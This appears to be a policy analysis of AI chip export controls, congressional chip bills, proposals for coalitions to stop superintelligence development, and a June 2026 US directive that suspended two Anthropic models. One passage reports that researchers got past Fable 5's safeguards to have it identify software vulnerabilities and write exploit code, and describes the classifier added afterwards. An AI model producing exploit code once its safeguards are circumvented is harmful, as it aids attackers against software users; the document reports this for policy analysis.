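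Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they were pausing some deliveries while they applied for licences. Samsung's customers include ByteDance and Baidu's AI chip unit. ChinaTalk takes the same report to mean that shipments to those two had stopped, but Asianet Newsable says the Financial Times did not establish this. Neither account gives the value of the orders.

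Much of this loss may be temporary. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and an industry insider told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license those chips. Waiting for a license could still delay production significantly. Another source, quoted by The Vanguard USA, expects the rule to hurt new chip companies in many Asian countries, most of which have no part in the dispute with China. These companies can comment to BIS until 19 January 2027, but they have far less influence than Nvidia.

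### Who will enforce the November rule

BIS has to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who was surprised by this, having never seen another agency write a BIS rule. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent pushed the rule through. The officials who most wanted the rule will therefore not decide on licences.

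Lutnick, who oversees BIS, faces accusations that he delayed action against smuggling. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena to make him testify if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. His department approved about 879,000 advanced chips for companies in China but sent back the applications for 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia.

BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year, and it may struggle to handle even that many. ChinaTalk reports that BIS has become much slower at processing licences over the past few years, and some of the new applications will require it to trace a data centre's customers through several countries. BIS has not published the criteria it will use to decide them.

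A staff shortage at BIS would weaken the rule mainly against companies that operate without a licence. Those that apply for one could still be held back, because a slow answer can work like a refusal. To stop a data centre that carries on without a licence, BIS has to notice the breach, prove it and act, which can take a long time. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after someone blocked inspections of some shipments, and the government blacklisted the company about seventeen months later.

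BIS can also put pressure on governments that tolerate evasion. Penalties under the rule include import restrictions and new licence requirements. Using them against Malaysia or Singapore would also hurt the United States, since both are important trading partners. Trump would probably have to approve, so enforcement depends partly on a president who helped to bring Huang back and wants to preserve the truce with Xi.

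### What the defence bill would put beyond the president's reach

BIS can revise its rules whenever the administration changes its mind, but only Congress can repeal a law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott became the last of the lawmakers involved to approve adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips.

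As of 4 December none of the three chip bills was law. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 in July, but the Senate's 50–46 vote on beginning debate fell short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congressional leaders have since negotiated a combined version, which both chambers still have to pass and send to the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in it. Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for last changes while the two versions are being combined, and that the three bills came through that stage almost intact, unlike the GAIN AI Act.

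The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's latest attempt, would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-standard chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also prevent Chinese companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres, a measure Senator Dave McCormick supports. If the data centre provisions match the November rule, enacting them would stop the administration from withdrawing that restriction on its own.

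The ban on Blackwell sales would change less at first. Trump already says he opposes selling those chips to China now, and he has suggested he might allow it after two or three years, which is longer than the act's 18 months. The act would mainly stop him from changing his mind early, for example in return for rare earths. It appears to leave H200 sales to case-by-case licensing, so Nvidia and Beijing could still bargain with the administration over those.

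Congress would also find it harder to correct its own mistakes. After it mistakenly put commercial satellites under military export rules, most of them stayed there for about fourteen years.

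## Whether the same restrictions could bind the leading American developers

The controls on China have some effect because Chinese developers want chips that Washington can withhold. The most advanced developers are mostly American, so restraining them would require similar power over American companies. Two proposals would give that power to a coalition of states. The American government already has some of it, as it showed in June 2026, and so do the companies that sell developers chips, computing power and electricity.

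### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

One plan calls on middle powers, countries that cannot compete seriously with the United States and China in AI, to act together. It aims to stop anyone, including both superpowers, from developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. According to the plan, a middle power's alternative is to ally itself with one superpower and hope the winner respects its sovereignty.

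The plan is for these countries to sign a binding agreement that takes effect once the signatories have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Waiting protects the first signatories from retaliation while they are too few to have much leverage. Members would then control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.

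If a country pursued more dangerous research, all the members would together impose stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In an extreme case they could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the research amounted to an imminent armed attack. These measures are meant to make staying out so damaging that one superpower would join, leaving the other isolated.

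The population requirement would be harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Canada have well over a fifth of the world's output but less than a tenth of its people. They would need India or several other populous countries to join, but those countries would add little control over the supply of chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could cut off most of that supply alone, but they have less than 3% of the world's population.

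### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, ask the United States and China to accept restrictions before other countries do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

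Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any above 10²². Members would locate their existing AI chips and move them to data centres that inspectors could check. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. MIRI recommends phasing in these measures, starting with transparency and verification methods.

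The founders would then recruit other countries by offering them access to computing power for permitted uses. Taiwan and the Netherlands would be key members because of their place in the supply chain. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines, and members would ban those countries' AI services. If a country outside the coalition still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, attack the project's computers and eventually seize or disable its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its AI data centres.

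American law would therefore restrain American developers, while export controls would mainly stop others from overtaking them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Although the United States and China have more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power, compliance would be difficult to check because the proposed limit on training is so low. About 320 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. They would fill 40 servers and draw about 400 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, enough for about 2,000 such runs at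 once. Inspectors would have to account for individual chips, including many that neither government can now locate.

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that industry would bear costs and that the political will does not yet exist. Their agreement would start with American consent, which is how it addresses the risk of American retaliation. The middle-power plan would start without that consent, so it depends much more on what the coalition could withhold.

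### What the chokepoints could withhold

If ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers all refused to sell their products, production of almost all new AI chips would stop. Switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's would not help developers, because IFP reports that almost all the leading American designs depend on the same TSMC packaging technology, which joins the processor to its memory.

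IFP also estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Combined with Epoch AI's figures, this implies that the country had roughly 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If three quarters of what American firms make in 2026 stays in the country, the American stock will grow by another 13 to 20 million. A complete year-long embargo would therefore prevent that stock from roughly doubling.

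American developers would keep the chips they already had. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the largest American training run uses 10% of the computing power the country could devote to training. Developers could make that run ten times as large by pooling their chips, without buying more. McGuire reports that leading training runs grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, and at that rate pooling would allow about 19 months of further growth. Competing companies would be reluctant to pool their chips, but a government that regarded the embargo as an attack might order them to.

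The United States could also make some chips at home. TSMC has a factory in Arizona, and Intel has its own factories and ASML machines. The Netherlands could stop ASML from servicing those machines, but Washington could retaliate by withholding the light sources for ASML's EUV machines, which ASML makes in San Diego. It could also withhold American chipmaking tools from the factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

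Both sides might then lose the ability to make advanced chips. A coalition that wanted to stop AI progress might accept this, but its members would also lose the phones, computers and cars that use those chips. TSMC would lose much of its best business. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

The coalition could easily see whether TSMC was still filling Nvidia's orders. Tracking chips sold through other countries would be harder, though American developers need so many chips that smuggling could replace only a small part of the loss. The coalition would see little of what happened inside American data centres unless the US government admitted inspectors. An embargo could slow a training project there, but the coalition might not know whether the project had stopped.

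### How Washington could break up the coalition

Washington might object even to much milder cooperation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea build enough AI capacity of their own to preserve some choice. It warns that the United States would probably respond by threatening licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or action against semiconductor imports. Washington could also use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part.

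These countries have much to lose. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led programme for secure AI supply chains. Reuters obtained an undated State Department draft letter saying that countries cannot combine the programme with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings notes that this wording is broad enough to cover efforts that have nothing to do with China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

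Washington's strongest threat is probably to withdraw its security guarantees. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are American treaty allies. A Taiwanese government would join an embargo only if it believed that American superintelligence was a greater danger to the island than the loss of American support.

Critics of the middle-power plan point out that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. One of the plan's drafters agrees and admits that the first version did not address this. He suggests very heavy penalties for defectors. These might hold an established coalition together, but they would also make joining riskier, since a country that gave in to American pressure would be punished by its partners. He adds that the coalition would need governments deeply convinced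 that superintelligence could cause extinction or let one superpower dominate the world permanently.

Critics also argue that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence in two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to get it. The drafter replies that this is why the plan includes a right of self-defence. He thinks severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to strengthen their military deterrence. This seems unlikely to work against the United States. Governments that depend on American protection are unlikely to threaten American data centres with force, and a serious threat could start the kind of war the plan is meant to prevent.

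Brookings accepts that the United States depends on European and Asian suppliers, but argues against using that dependence as leverage because it would invite a confrontation. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, warns that countries respond to such pressure by building their own supply, as South Korea did after Japan restricted chip chemicals in 2019. But EUV machines would be much harder to replace than those chemicals.

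Import restrictions look more practical. Brookings reports that large American technology companies have already changed their behavior because they need access to the European market. A coalition could admit AI services only from developers that let outside testers examine each model before release. A company could meet that demand without giving up its business. Coalition members would lose some useful services, though, and might have to apply the same rule to freely downloadable Chinese models, which are much harder to keep out. American developers could also decide that the market was not worth the delay from testing.

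### How one letter shut off two models

The American government restricted Anthropic in June 2026 without needing a coalition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its two newest models inside or outside the United States. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models remained available.

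| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposed the licence requirement, and Anthropic suspended both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer because it is intended for cybersecurity specialists. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

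Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the method gave attackers little they could not already get. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

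### An uncertain legal basis

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American export control on a particular frontier AI model. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS require a single company to get a licence without first publishing a rule. Kessler said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

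According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS regulations let the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for that concern, because the models can reportedly help attackers, but says using these grounds to cover every foreign person worldwide is unprecedented.

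It is also unclear whether using a model involves an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives answers to prompts but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign developers can use the answers to distil the model. But the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

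Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, challenged the directive in court on 23 June. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The government had therefore kept two models off the market for more than two weeks without a court ruling on its legal argument.

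### What the directive cost and changed

The known harms are hard to express in dollars. Legion said it had instantly lost its main development tool and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion is suing the government, so it has reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and Anthropic's older models were still available. But a customer with a product built around Fable 5 would have had to change and retest that product.

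Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models also weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The first exemption, on 26 June, covered American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Washington may have relented partly because these organisations needed Mythos 5.

The directive's lasting harm to Anthropic may be uncertainty. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to list its shares. Fortune (2026) suggests that the government's ability to turn off its models could impede the listing. If investors demanded a higher return for that risk, the directive would have raised Anthropic's cost of capital, which a small divestment campaign probably could not do.

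The directive also seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct. The company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming too. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. DW reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the restrictions cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

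This is stronger evidence than anything from the chip controls on China that a restriction can make a developer change course. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Anthropic was already working with the government and says its promises partly reflect that work. The government also does not seem to have stated its terms clearly at first. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to lift the requirement and who would decide.

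Other developers noticed the directive. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another company, at the government's request, released its newest models first to a small group of trusted partners. A June executive order had created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that threats work better than sanctions already in force, which suggests that the threat of BIS action may affect developers more than the original directive did.

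The directive did well in the short term on the four tests used for input restrictions. It withheld all access to both models, Anthropic had no other legal way to sell them, and the government could easily check whether the company had complied. The directive mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers, although the loss to cyber defence might have made a long suspension hard to sustain.

But the directive restricted products and left Anthropic with its chips, money and other models. Anthropic could continue training, although for two weeks its foreign employees could not use the two newest models in their work. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. The government would probably need different powers to stop a company from training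 a model for its own use in the United States. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in law.

### When a private supplier refuses

Private suppliers can act without such a law, but they usually do so for commercial or legal reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes programming tools. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would have been supplying a direct competitor. This looks more like commercial rivalry than an attempt to make AI development safer. Cursor can still offer its customers models from other developers.

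The cloud and chip companies that dropped Chinese customers, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed and Oracle with Tencent, were mostly avoiding legal trouble. Microsoft is a better example of a company refusing on principle. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud-storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence that supported parts of a press report about mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, though it also acted under pressure from employees and the press. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, so even a sincere refusal by one supplier can leave the customer free to use another.

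No supplier currently has a comparable reason to drop a leading AI developer. Such a developer may rent hundreds of thousands of chips, and some suppliers, such as Amazon and Nvidia, have also invested in the developers they serve. Suppliers that agreed to refuse a developer might violate American competition law. A government order to all suppliers would remove that legal risk and stop competitors from taking the business that a supplier turned away.

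### How several suppliers protect a developer

Developers buy from more than one company, which helps them bargain over prices and means that no single supplier can shut down all their work by refusing to sell to them. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. OpenAI rents computing power from several cloud companies.

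Switching to another kind of chip still takes time, because engineers have to adapt the software and a large training run cannot easily change chips partway through. A developer that already uses more than one kind can switch much faster than one that has to learn a new system after losing its supplier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gets 40% of its computing power from one supplier, 35% from another and 25% from a third. If the largest supplier refuses to continue, the developer keeps 60%. If the remaining computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it will return to the original total in about 6.7 months (12 × ln(1/0.6) ÷ ln(2.5)). A developer that depended entirely on the first supplier would have no computing power until it found another.

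Replacing the lost 40% sooner would require a supplier with spare chips, and few suppliers have any in 2026. IFP reports that Nvidia's newest chips are sold out, that demand for Google's exceeds supply and that Amazon expected to have committed almost all of its latest chips by the middle of the year. A refusal could therefore hurt a developer more now than it would if chips were plentiful. The shortage would also let the supplier find another tenant quickly, so it would lose less revenue by refusing.

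Using several suppliers protects a developer only against the loss of one of them. It would not help much if TSMC stopped production, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on it. It did not help Anthropic in June either, because the directive covered the models wherever customers used them.

### Electricity

Developers have fewer alternatives for electricity within one place, since every chip in a data centre needs it and the local grid may have no spare capacity. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause can delay new projects whoever owns them, but it does not disconnect chips already running. Developers can also build in another state or generate power on site, though that may take longer and cost more. Many states would have to restrict new connections together to slow the whole industry, and each would have to give up investment that a neighbour might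 accept.
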